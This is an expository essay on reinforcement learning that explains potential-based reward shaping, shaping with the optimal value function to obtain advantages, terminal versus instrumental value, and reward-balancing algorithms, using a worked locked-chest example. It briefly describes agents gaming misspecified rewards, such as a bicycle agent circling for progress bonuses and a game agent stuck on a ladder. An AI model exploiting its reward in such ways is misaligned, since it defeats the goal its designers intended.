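# Shaping with the Optimal Value Function and the Distinction Between Reward and Value

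## Rewards, values and potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies agents that learn by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and its task is to maximise its total reward over time. The task's designer chooses the reward function, the rule that assigns these numbers. The same behaviour can be best under different reward functions. Designers use this fact in reward shaping, adding rewards to make a task easier to learn. Potential-based shaping, which dates from 1999, is a form of reward shaping that never changes which behaviour is best.

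People commonly read the reward function as a list of what the agent values for its own sake, and everything else it pursues as a means to those things. This reading needs a defence, because a designer can use potential-based shaping to change the rewards without changing which behaviour is optimal.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s,a,s') and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. It also has dynamics: the probabilities with which action a in state s leads to each next state s'. These depend only on the present state and action and not on how the agent got there, which is what "Markov" means. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. An agent that follows a policy traces out a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of the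 trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 contributes 9 to the return if it is delayed by one step and 8.1 if it is delayed by two. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected return from every starting state.

The optimal value function V*(s) is the expected return from state s for an agent that acts optimally from there on. The optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the expected return for an agent that takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Their difference, A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), is the optimal advantage. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, and its magnitude is the expected return lost by taking that action instead of an optimal one.

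V* and Q* obey the Bellman optimality equation. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, on average over the possible next states, and a state is worth as much as its best action. In symbols, with E for the average over next states s':

Q*(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s') + γV*(s') ]

V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s,a)

When γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, these equations have only one bounded solution, so any bounded functions that satisfy them are V* and Q*.

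An agent stands in front of a locked chest. It starts in the state "no key", where it can fetch the key, for a reward of −1, or wander, which leaves it in the same state. In the state "key", it can open the chest, which gives a reward of 10 and leads to the end state "treasure", or wait, which leaves it in the same state. A second end state, "empty", gives no reward, and no action reaches it as long as the chest is full. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and γ = 0.9.

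| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no key | fetch | key | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 0 |
| no key | wander | no key | 0 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | −0.8 |
| key | open | treasure | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| key | wait | key | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | −1 |

The optimal values are easiest to calculate backwards from the end state, which has value 0 because no rewards follow it. In "key", the agent can collect a reward of 10 immediately, and waiting only delays it, so V* = 10. In "no key", fetching the key gives a reward of −1 and leads to "key", for a total of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Wandering only delays this, so V* = 8. The agent receives no reward for holding the key, so the value of 10 in "key" comes entirely from the reward it can still get from the chest.

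### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding an agent for progress can go badly wrong, though it is tempting in the many tasks where reward comes late and rarely. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen illustrates the problem with a short track where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100, without discounting. If each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The agent then gains 1 per round trip, so going back and forth forever yields more reward than reaching the goal.

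A bonus can just as easily spoil the chest task. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 2 for every step that ends with the agent holding the key. An agent that holds the key and waits forever collects a discounted return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, compared with 10 for opening the chest, so the optimal policy never opens it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general repair, which is to take back for lost progress what one pays for progress gained. The designer picks a potential, any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and adds to the reward of each step the term

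F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

On Klassen's track, with a potential that rises by 3 at each step, a step forward still earns the extra 3 but a step back now loses 3, so the total reward for a round trip is −2, as it was under the original rewards. The word "potential" comes from physics, and Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show that the analogy is exact enough to build a calculus on. The energy needed to move through a conservative force field depends only on the start and end points, as does the total that F adds to a trajectory.

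When the agent arrives at a state s', shaping adds γΦ(s') to its reward. At the next step, as MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) explains, shaping subtracts Φ(s'), which is the same amount after discounting. The shaping terms therefore cancel, except for the first term, −Φ(s₀), and a last term that goes to zero over an endless trajectory if Φ is bounded. Because the agent cannot influence its starting state, shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same constant.

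Ng and colleagues stated their theorem in two halves. The first is that potential-based shaping is safe: the original task and the shaped one have the same optimal policies. The proof, in the version Klassen gives, takes only a few lines. Start from the Bellman equation for the original reward and subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add γΦ(s') inside the average and subtract it again inside the maximum, which is legitimate because Φ(s') is the same number for every action a' available in s':

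Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over a' of (Q*(s',a') − Φ(s')) ]

The first three terms inside the brackets are the shaped reward, so the function Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. Only one bounded function satisfies that equation, so this function is the task's optimal action value. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the best action remains best by the same margin. Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

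We can check this with the chest example. Let Φ be 5 in "key" and 0 everywhere else. The reward is now −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 for fetching, 10 − 5 = 5 for opening, −0.5 for waiting and still 0 for wandering. The value of "key" has dropped from 10 to 5, and that of "no key" is still 8. Opening still has an action value 1 higher than waiting, and fetching 0.8 higher than wandering, as in the table.

The potential was 0 in the end states because an episode has no later step that could cancel the last potential. If "treasure" had a potential of −20 and every other state had 0, opening the chest would give a reward of 10 − 18 = −8, and the agent would do better to wait forever. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that the 1999 theorem concerned tasks without end and did not include the condition that no potential be left over when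 an episode ends. Grześ added this condition in 2017. It is usually met by setting Φ to 0 in every end state.

The second half of the theorem is that no other extra reward is safe, and people tend to overstate it. The appendix of *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, states that if no potential yields the extra reward F, then there exist some dynamics and some reward function for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. These dynamics and this reward function can depend on F, so the result applies to a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the dynamics in advance. A designer who does know the dynamics can add many other rewards without harm.

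A penalty of 0.5 for wandering makes a bad action worse and changes nothing else, and no potential can produce it. To give a reward of −0.5 for staying put in "no key", Φ would have to be 5 there, and then the reward for fetching the key or for waiting would also have to change. The penalty does no harm while the chest is full. But suppose that opening the chest leads to "empty". The key is then worthless, and the agent does best to wander forever, for a return of 0, since fetching the key has a return of −1. With the penalty, wandering forever has a return of −5, so the agent fetches the useless key. With the potential of 5 on "key" instead, the agent still chooses correctly. Fetching the key gives an immediate reward of 3.5, but the state it leads to is now worth −5, or −4.5 after discounting. The total is −1, the same as without shaping, so the agent wanders.

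Jenner and colleagues prove that even a designer who can rule out certain transitions, like someone who knows where the walls of a maze are, has no safe additions beyond potential-based ones. Their proof requires that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions could lead to them. A designer with full knowledge of the task can safely make other changes too. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all the changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Bahrpeyma reviews several methods that work in this wider space, most of them for bonuses that reward an agent for exploring. These methods stay safe by making extra assumptions, for instance that the task has a fixed end, or by applying corrections based on the learner's own estimates of value.

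### Terminal and instrumental value

Something has terminal value for an agent, often called "intrinsic" value in philosophy, if the agent values it for its own sake. It has instrumental value if the agent values it for what it is expected to lead to. Everyday language blurs the two. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that English uses the same verb, "want", for keeping a sick sister alive and for giving her penicillin, though the penicillin is only a means to keeping her alive. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), he tries to distinguish the two kinds of value with a decision system simple enough to write as a computer program.

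The system has a set of outcomes, a set of actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a probability for each outcome given each action. Suppose the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and she survives with probability 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. Giving penicillin then has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3, and the system picks the action with the larger value. Utility is a property of outcomes, and expected utility is a property of actions. Both are real numbers, but a programmer would call it a type error to use one in place of the other, just as it would be to use a wind speed as a temperature. Yudkowsky describes a philosopher who makes this error. The philosopher claims that everyone is selfish, and when someone mentions a mother who dies to save her son, he replies that she must have attached great importance to that decision.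 His claim was about the utility of outcomes, but his reply is about the expected utility of her act.

This first version has no instrumental values, because actions lead directly to outcomes. They appear once the system represents how events cause other events. If event B reliably leads to a valued event C, a planner saves effort by aiming for B first. On this account, instrumental value is a computational shortcut, and a planner should drop it wherever B stops leading to C. It also depends strictly on beliefs about facts. Someone who wants to give their sister penicillin would stop wanting to if they came to believe that it causes pneumonia, even though what they want for her hasn't changed.

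In reinforcement learning, the reward function seems to give the terminal values and the value function the instrumental ones. In the chest example, the 10 for the treasure is a reward and the 10 for the key is a value, which falls to 0 if the chest is empty even though the reward function stays the same. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use this mapping explicitly in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, where a reward function that "conflates" reward and value is one that mixes terminal goals with instrumental ones. Formally, such a function is, up to scale and a constant, a weighted average of the true reward and V*, with some positive weight on V*. Van Roy (2025) uses chess as a clean example in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes. The reward is 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for every other position, because a player cares about the queen only as far as she helps to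 win. The philosopher Aronowitz (2024) writes in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that recent work on decision-making suggests people may represent the same pair, the instrumental expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes.

The mapping matters in practice because agents go wrong when someone rewards a means as if it were an end. Van Roy describes an agent that learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward function fitted to human choices between short clips of play. The player must climb a ladder to get a key, and people presumably favoured clips that showed the character climbing it. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and got stuck there.

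Still, the usual mapping goes beyond Yudkowsky's system by reading terminal value off each single reward. His utilities belong to complete outcomes, and the nearest thing to a complete outcome in a Markov decision process is a whole trajectory, with the return as its utility. The LessWrong entry *terminal vs instrumental* gives the usual mapping some support. It calls a preference terminal when the agent derives it locally, without looking at further consequences, and a reward for one step is about as local as anything could be. But shaping changes single rewards. With a potential of 5 on "key", the reward for fetching the key rises from -1 to 3.5, and the reward for the treasure falls from 10 to 5. By the usual mapping, the shaped agent wants the key for its own sake, while the unshaped agent wants it only for the chest. Yet the same policies are optimal for both under any transition dynamics,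 and the designer could have chosen any other potential, including V*. Does the difference between the two reward functions then reflect any difference in what the agents value, or does shaping show that reward was never a record of terminal value?

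## How the optimal value function turns rewards into advantages

A designer who chooses V* as the potential adds γV*(s') − V*(s) to the reward of each step. The result is the V*-shaped reward:

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γV*(s') − V*(s)

The first two terms are the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The last term is the best return the agent could expect before it acted. For an optimal action, the first two terms add up to the last on average, so the expected V*-shaped reward is zero. Their average sum is lower for every other action, which makes the expected shaped reward negative.

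### The derivation

Shaping with a potential Φ lowers the optimal value of every action in state s by Φ(s). Put V* in place of Φ, and let a prime mark the quantities of the shaped task:

Q'*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = A*(s,a)

The best action in s has Q*(s,a) = V*(s), so every state of the shaped task has an optimal value of zero:

V'*(s) = max over a of Q'*(s,a) = V*(s) − V*(s) = 0

The Bellman equation for the shaped task then loses its term for the future, and only the immediate reward remains:

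Q'*(s,a) = E[ R'(s,a,s') + γV'*(s') ] = E[ R'(s,a,s') ]

The first and last lines together show that the expected V*-shaped reward of an action is its optimal advantage. This can also be derived more directly. V*(s) does not depend on the next state, so it can move outside the average, and the average of the other two terms is Q*(s,a) by definition. This leaves Q*(s,a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action, or for all the best actions if several tie.

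This reward has two forms. The transition form, R(s,a,s') + γV*(s') − V*(s), has one value for each possible next state. The averaged form is the average of the transition form over next states, which equals A*(s,a). The two forms are equal in the chest task, where every action has only one possible result, but they can differ when an action's result is random.

| Action | Original reward | γV*(s') | V*(s) | V*-shaped reward |
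|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch | −1 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| wander | 0 | 7.2 | 8 | −0.8 |
| open | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| wait | 0 | 9 | 10 | −1 |

Shaping removes both the reward of 10 for the treasure and the penalty of 1 for fetching the key, leaving only penalties for wandering and waiting. In the original task, wandering in "no key" gives 0 and fetching gives −1, so an agent that cared only about its next reward would never pick up the key. In the shaped task, the same agent behaves optimally. No potential is left over at the end of an episode, as required, because V* is zero in the end states.

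Ng and colleagues remarked in 1999, when they introduced potential-based shaping, that V* is a particularly good potential, because the value function of the shaped task is zero everywhere and an agent has only the non-zero Q-values left to learn. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) found this explanation inadequate, because an agent does not know in advance which Q-values are zero, so it is unclear why the others should be easier to learn. They attributed the benefit to credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action deserves the credit for a late reward. Their Theorem 3.1 states that shaping with V* is optimal for credit assignment and learning efficiency. The proof derives the signs of the rewards, much as above, and then argues that an agent can recognise a mistake as soon as it receives a negative reward, and can penalise the action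 without having to account for possible later benefits.

The first part of that proof is solid, but its use of "optimal" is less precise because it neither defines a measure of learning efficiency nor compares V* with other potentials. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) give a precise version of the idea in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. They prove that if the highest reward in every state is zero, the optimal policies are exactly those that always take an action with the highest immediate reward. No return can then exceed zero, and an agent gets zero by always taking a zero-reward action. The V*-shaped reward meets this condition, so an agent can act optimally without planning.

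Another measure of the gain is how quickly value iteration, a standard algorithm, converges. Value iteration starts with a guess for the value of each state, often zero, and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. In the original chest task, the first sweep finds the value of 10 for "key" but leaves "no key" at 0. The second sweep uses the value of "key" to give "no key" its value of 8. Parr (2024) points out in the lecture slides *Shaping* that with V* as the potential, value iteration from zero converges in a single iteration, because zero is already the correct value for every state.

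### One representative for each class of rewards

The original rewards of the chest task belong to an infinite class of reward functions that shaping can turn into one another. A* picks out a single member of this class. If the dynamics and discount factor are fixed and we compare rewards averaged over next states, two reward functions differ by potential-based shaping exactly when they have the same A*.

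One direction is immediate. If R₂ is R₁ shaped with Φ, then Q₂* = Q₁* − Φ and V₂* = V₁* − Φ. The potential cancels when we subtract one from the other, so A₂* = A₁*. For the other direction, suppose that the two advantage functions are equal. Write each one as an expected V*-shaped reward:

E[ R₁ + γV₁*(s') − V₁*(s) ] = E[ R₂ + γV₂*(s') − V₂*(s) ]

Now solve for the second reward, with Φ standing for V₁* − V₂*:

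E[ R₂ ] = E[ R₁ + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) ]

This is shaping, and the potential is the difference between the two optimal value functions.

If an action can lead to two different states, a designer can raise the reward for one result and lower it for the other so that the average stays the same. This changes no action value, and in general no potential can produce the change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore states that A* determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution among next states. Skalse and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that Q* determines it up to redistribution alone. Given Q*, one can find V* by taking the maximum in each state, then subtract the expected discounted value of the next state from Q* to recover the expected reward. This fails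 with A* because its maximum is zero in every state, whatever V* was.

The chest task with a potential of 5 on "key" shows how the cancellation works. Shaping its rewards again, now with its own optimal values of 8 and 5, gives the same advantages as before: fetching 3.5 + 4.5 − 8 = 0, wandering −0.8, opening 5 − 5 = 0 and waiting −0.5 + 4.5 − 5 = −1. The extra penalty of 0.5 for wandering, however, changes its advantage from −0.8 to −1.3. This puts the rewards in a different class, because A* measures how much worse each bad action is than the best one, as well as showing which actions are good.

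Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every class contains exactly one reward function whose optimal values are all zero. The V*-shaped reward is such a function, so at least one exists. If there were two, some potential Φ would turn the first into the second. Shaping lowers every optimal value by Φ(s), and both optimal value functions are zero, so Φ is zero and the two reward functions are the same. They also show that this is the only member of the class whose highest reward in every state is zero, so one can recognise it without computing any values. In their smallest example, which has one state and two actions with rewards of 1 and 2, this member has rewards of −1 and 0.

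A reward function therefore contains the same information as its A* and V* together. In the chest task, the four original rewards correspond to two losses, 0.8 and 1, and two values, 8 and 10. Shaping can set the two values to anything but cannot change the two losses. Jenner and colleagues liken shaping to the gauge transformations of physics, which change a description without changing what it describes. In this analogy, choosing A* as the representative corresponds to fixing a gauge.

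Shaping with the value function of any fixed policy, optimal or not, yields the advantages relative to that policy, and these are also the same throughout a class. For example, the policy of wandering without the key and waiting with it has a return of zero from both states, so shaping with its value function changes nothing. The original rewards of the chest task are therefore already the advantages relative to that policy. V* is special because, after shaping with it, the best action in each state always has a reward of zero, so an agent can tell how to act directly from the rewards.

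### The normal form

Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same rewards through geometry in *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers*. They call a decision process normal if its optimal value is zero in every state, so normalising a process means shaping it with V*.

They describe each action by a vector that contains everything there is to know about it. The first entry is the reward. Then there is one entry for each state, which is γ times the probability that the action leads there. The entry for the state in which the agent takes the action has 1 subtracted from it. For the chest task, we can leave out "empty", which no action reaches, and treat "treasure" as a state in which the agent stays forever for a reward of 0:

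| Action | Reward | no key | key | treasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch | −1 | −1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| wander | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| open | 10 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| wait | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

A policy also has a vector, which is a 1 followed by the policy's value in each state. For the optimal policy, this is (1, 8, 10, 0). Multiplying the action and policy vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives the action's advantage relative to the policy. The advantage of fetching is −1 − 8 + 9 + 0 = 0, and the advantage of wandering is 0 − 0.8 + 0 + 0 = −0.8.

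We can picture each action as a point in space, with its reward as its height. The points with zero advantage relative to a given policy form a plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Actions above the plane would improve the policy, and actions below it would make it worse. Solving the task therefore means finding a plane that touches at least one action from every state and has no action above it. This plane is usually tilted because some states are worth more than others. Normalising the process levels the plane at a height of zero, so each action's reward then measures how far it falls below the best action in its state.

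A transformation of the rewards can change the value of one state by δ under every policy. For an action taken in that state, the reward r becomes r − δ(γp − 1), where p is the action's probability of leading back to the same state. For an action taken elsewhere, r becomes r − δγp, where p is its probability of leading to that state. This is potential-based shaping with a potential of −δ on one state and zero on the others. With δ = −5 for "key", it gives the familiar rewards of 3.5, 0, 5 and −0.5. Mustafin and colleagues prove that the transformation preserves the advantage of every action relative to every policy. Applying it to each state with δ = −V*(s) normalises the process, making every optimal value zero.

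### Reward balancing

The normal form suggests solving a decision process by repeatedly adjusting the rewards until the highest one in every state is zero, and then picking the actions with zero reward. Mustafin and colleagues take this approach and call their main algorithm safe reward balancing. Most other algorithms leave the rewards unchanged and look for the values.

The algorithm first subtracts the highest reward in the whole process from every reward, so that none is positive. In the chest task, it subtracts 10 from every reward, including the reward for staying in "treasure", which would otherwise become better relative to everything else. In each round, it then computes a δ for each state separately. It divides each action's reward by 1 − γp, where p is the probability of staying in the same state, which gives the discounted reward the agent would collect by repeating the action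 until it leaves the state. The δ is the highest of these numbers with its sign reversed. The algorithm updates all the states at the same time. The method is "safe" in the sense that no reward ever becomes positive.

In the first round, fetching the key scores −11 and wandering scores −10/(1 − 0.9) = −100, so δ is 11 for "no key". Opening the chest scores 0, so δ is 0 for "key". Staying in "treasure" scores −100, so δ is 100 there. The rewards then develop as follows:

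| | fetch | wander | open | wait | stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After subtracting 10 | −11 | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Round 1 | 0 | −8.9 | −90 | −10 | 0 |
| Round 2 | −81 | −8.9 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Round 3 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

After three rounds the rewards are exactly the optimal advantages. Every row has the same optimal policy, since shaping produces each row from the one before it, but only in the last row is the action with the highest reward in each state always optimal. After round 1, waiting looks better than opening the chest, because the large penalty for staying in "treasure" has moved onto the action that leads there. After round 2, the penalty has moved back another step, and fetching the key looks terrible.

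The three rounds match a bound proved by Mustafin and colleagues. They call a process hierarchical if its states can be ranked so that every action leads either back to the same state or to a lower-ranked one. For such a process, the algorithm finds the exact solution in at most as many rounds as there are ranks. Here there are three ranks, "treasure", "key" and "no key".

For other processes the algorithm only approaches the solution, so it needs a rule for when to stop. If no reward is positive and the best reward in every state is at least −ρ, an agent that always takes the best immediate reward loses at most ρ/(1 − γ) compared with an optimal agent. After round 2, the worst state is "no key", where the best reward is −8.9, so the bound is 89. The true loss is 8, the return the agent misses by wandering forever.

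A second bound concerns the rewards themselves. After t rounds, each one differs from the optimal advantage by at most

2 r_max γᵗ / (1 − γ)

Here r_max, the size of the best starting reward in the worst state, measures how far the algorithm has to go. In the chest task r_max is 10, and the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 only after 73 rounds, although the algorithm is exact after 3. The bound is loose here because it also has to cover processes with loops, where each round removes only part of the error. If the optimal policy is unique, the algorithm can also use the bound to discard any action whose reward falls below zero by more than the bound, since that action cannot be optimal.

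The convergence theorem shows when reward balancing can converge faster than value iteration. In each round, the error bound shrinks by a factor of at most γ, and by more if actions often leave the agent in the same state. If every action has at least a 50% chance of this and γ is 0.9, the factor is about 0.82. In experiments with 100 states and γ = 0.95, Mustafin and colleagues found that reward balancing needed fewer rounds than value iteration when these self-loops were frequent. Without self-loops, the two algorithms performed almost identically, and the researchers prove that they are equivalent in this case when the dynamics are known.

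The method probably avoids values less than its inventors claim, because it stores them in the rewards instead of in a separate table. Baroncini and colleagues prove that a series of such adjustments normalises the process if and only if the adjustments add up to its optimal value function, V*. (Their adjustments have the opposite sign to δ.) In the chest task, the values of δ add up to 92 for "no key", 90 for "key" and 100 for "treasure". The initial subtraction of 10 per step lowered every value by 100, so reversing the signs and adding 100 gives the optimal values, 8, 10 and 0.

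The case for reward balancing is stronger when the dynamics are unknown and an algorithm can only sample the outcomes of actions. The number of samples it needs to find a nearly optimal policy grows on the same scale as for Q-learning, the standard method, with slightly better logarithmic factors. It needs no learning rate, and K workers can share the sampling so that each draws only about 1/K of the samples. However, each round overwrites the rewards, and if a round relies on a poor estimate of the dynamics, the new rewards are no longer an exact shaping of the old ones. Reward balancing then has to start again, whereas Q-learning can correct a bad estimate with more data.

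Later work uses the normal form mainly in proofs. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, goes through the same sequence of policies before and after normalisation. So does value iteration if its starting values are adjusted to match. A proof can therefore assume that all optimal values are zero without losing generality. Mustafin, Pakharev and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms*, use this to show that value iteration eventually converges faster than the rate γ if the optimal policy keeps visiting every state without falling into a fixed cycle. They also show that policy iteration on a process with two states needs at most as many rounds as the two states have actions in total. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) extends normalisation to tasks without discounting, where the agent maximises its average reward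 per step. This works if the optimal policy settles into the same set of states wherever it starts. Baroncini and colleagues treat normalisation as a control problem in which the potential is the input that steers the rewards.

### Reduced costs and shortest paths

The subtraction that turns rewards into advantages is older than reward shaping. One can write the search for V* as a linear program, the task of minimising a sum subject to linear constraints. Minimise the sum of the state values, with the constraint that no state may be worth less than any of its actions:

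V(s) ≥ E[ R(s,a,s') + γV(s') ] for every state s and action a

As *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes, any general method for linear programs, including the simplex algorithm, can solve this one. At the solution, V is V*, and the slack in each constraint is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), the negative of the optimal advantage. In the chest task, the slacks are 0 for fetching, 0.8 for wandering, 0 for opening and 1 for waiting.

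Advantages correspond to reduced costs in linear programming. The simplex algorithm keeps a current plan and a price for each resource. The reduced cost of an option outside the plan is its own cost, adjusted for the resources it uses or provides at those prices. In the linear program for a decision process, the variables are how often the agent takes each action, and the prices are the values of the states. The reduced cost of an action is therefore its advantage relative to the current policy, up to a sign. The simplex algorithm repeatedly brings in an action that would improve the plan and recalculates the prices, stopping when no such action is left.

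Shortest-path algorithms use the same device. Each junction on a map gets a potential h, and the length of each road from u to v changes from w to w + h(v) − h(u). As in shaping, the potentials cancel along a route, so the shortest route stays the shortest. Johnson's algorithm uses such potentials to remove negative lengths. If h is the true distance to the destination, the new length of a road is the detour it causes. For example, if a 2-kilometre road leads from a junction 5 kilometres from the destination to one 4 kilometres from it, the new length is 2 + 4 − 5 = 1, and taking this road makes the trip 1 kilometre longer than necessary. Roads on a shortest route have a new length of 0. The new length corresponds to the V*-shaped reward without discounting, with costs in place of rewards.

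### The price of V*

All of this requires knowing V*. Mustafin and colleagues concede that one cannot normalise an arbitrary process without solving it, because the optimal values are unknown. The shaped task is easy because the work of finding V* was done beforehand. Baroncini and colleagues call shaping with V* in a single step ideal but impractical, and use it as a model for slower methods.

If both V* and the dynamics are known, shaping with V* is not useful, because the Bellman equation gives Q* from V* in one step and the best action is the one with the largest Q*. Zou and colleagues point out that one cannot derive a policy from V* this way without the dynamics. A designer who knows V* can then use shaping to help a learner that does not know where its actions lead. The learner does not have to predict the next state, because the shaped reward already takes that state's value into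 account.

Designers more often have an estimate of V* than V* itself. Zou and colleagues train a neural network on a range of related tasks and use its estimate of the state values as the potential in a new task. A wrong estimate cannot change the optimal policy, but it can make the immediate rewards misleading again. If the potential is off by at most ε in every state, the comparison between two actions in the same state shifts by at most 2γε, because the current state's potential affects both equally. In the chest task, the smallest gap between the best and second-best action is 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the optimal action therefore still has the highest immediate reward as long as ε is below 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. If ε is larger, the agent may have to look ahead again.

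## What the shaped reward keeps and what it loses

In the transition form, shaping lowers the return of every complete trajectory from a given starting state by the same amount, so any trajectory that was better than another stays better by the same margin. In the chest task, the treasure therefore still counts in the returns, even though fetching the key and opening the chest both have a V*-shaped reward of 0.

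### The return of a complete trajectory

Write R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on for the original rewards along a trajectory through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. In the transition form, the shaped return is

[R₀ + γV*(s₁) − V*(s₀)] + γ[R₁ + γV*(s₂) − V*(s₁)] + γ²[R₂ + γV*(s₃) − V*(s₂)] + …

As with any potential, the shaping terms cancel from one step to the next, which makes this a telescoping sum. After n steps, only the two ends remain:

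shaped return = original return + γⁿV*(sₙ) − V*(s₀)

Over a complete trajectory, the term for the last state vanishes, so the shaped return is the original return minus V*(s₀). In the chest task, V* is 8 for "no key":

| Trajectory from "no key" | Original return | V*-shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| fetch, open | 8 | 0 |
| wander, fetch, open | 7.2 | −0.8 |
| fetch, wait, open | 7.1 | −0.9 |
| wander forever | 0 | −8 |

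The identity holds for each trajectory as well as on average, so shaping lowers a policy's whole distribution of returns from s₀ by V*(s₀) without changing its shape. Ranking policies by their worst possible return from a given state therefore gives the same order under either reward function.

We can no longer tell from the shaped reward which starting states are better. An agent that starts with the key can get a return of 10 and one that starts without it can get 8, but the best shaped return is 0 in both cases.

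Shaping can also change how unfinished trajectories compare, because their shaped totals still include the term γⁿV*(sₙ). After one step, an agent that fetched the key has collected −1 and an agent that wandered has collected 0. Their shaped totals are 0 and −0.8, which reverses the order.

Potential-based shaping is the only change to the rewards that shifts returns in this way. Jenner and colleagues prove that if an extra reward adds up to the same total along all endless trajectories from the same state, some bounded potential produces it. The potential is easy to find. Suppose a change to the rewards lowers the return of every trajectory from s by P(s). Take a trajectory that steps from s to s', and let G be its original return and G₁ the original return of the part that starts in s'. The original reward for the step is R = G − γG₁, so the new reward is

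(G − P(s)) − γ(G₁ − P(s')) = R + γP(s') − P(s)

This is shaping with P as the potential.

### A chest with an uncertain prize

Suppose that opening the chest now leads to "treasure", with a reward of 20, or to "empty", with a reward of 0, each with probability one half. The expected reward for opening is still 10, so V*, Q* and A* are the same as before. The best plan is still to fetch the key and open the chest, but it now has two possible results:

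| Reward | Result | Fetch | Open | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | prize | −1 | 20 | −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17 |
| Original | nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Transition form | prize | 0 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Transition form | nothing | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0.9 × (−10) = −9 |
| Averaged form | prize | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged form | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The returns in the transition form are 9 and −9, which are the original 17 and −1, each reduced by 8. Finding the prize still gives 20 more reward than finding nothing. The transition form splits this difference into 10 above and 10 below what the agent could expect when it held the key.

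Shaping can also move the credit for a prize from the step at which the agent receives it to an earlier step at which the agent's prospects improve. Suppose the lucky chest contains a voucher, which the agent can cash for 20 at the next step. Holding the voucher is worth 20, and the agent has an even chance of finding it, so holding the key is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. In the original rewards, opening the chest earns nothing and cashing the voucher earns 20. In the transition form, opening the chest earns 0.9 × 20 − 9 = 9 if the voucher is there and −9 if it isn't, and cashing it earns 20 − 20 = 0. Opening a chest with an even chance of an immediate prize of 18 would also earn 9 or −9, so the shaped reward for a successful opening is the same whether the agent has found a prize or only a means of getting one.

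### Decisions and outcomes

The averaged form gives 0 on both paths because opening the chest was the right decision either way. Two more trajectories show how differently the two forms can judge the same behaviour:

| Trajectory | Original return | Transition form | Averaged form |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetch, open, find the prize | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| wander, fetch, open, find the prize | 15.3 | 7.3 | −0.8 |
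| fetch, open, find nothing | −1 | −9 | 0 |
| fetch, wait forever | −1 | −9 | −9 |

The last two trajectories have the same original return, and the transition form scores them equally. The averaged form gives the agent that found nothing a perfect score and the one that never tried the lowest score in the table. It also ranks the agent that found nothing above the one that wandered first and then found the prize.

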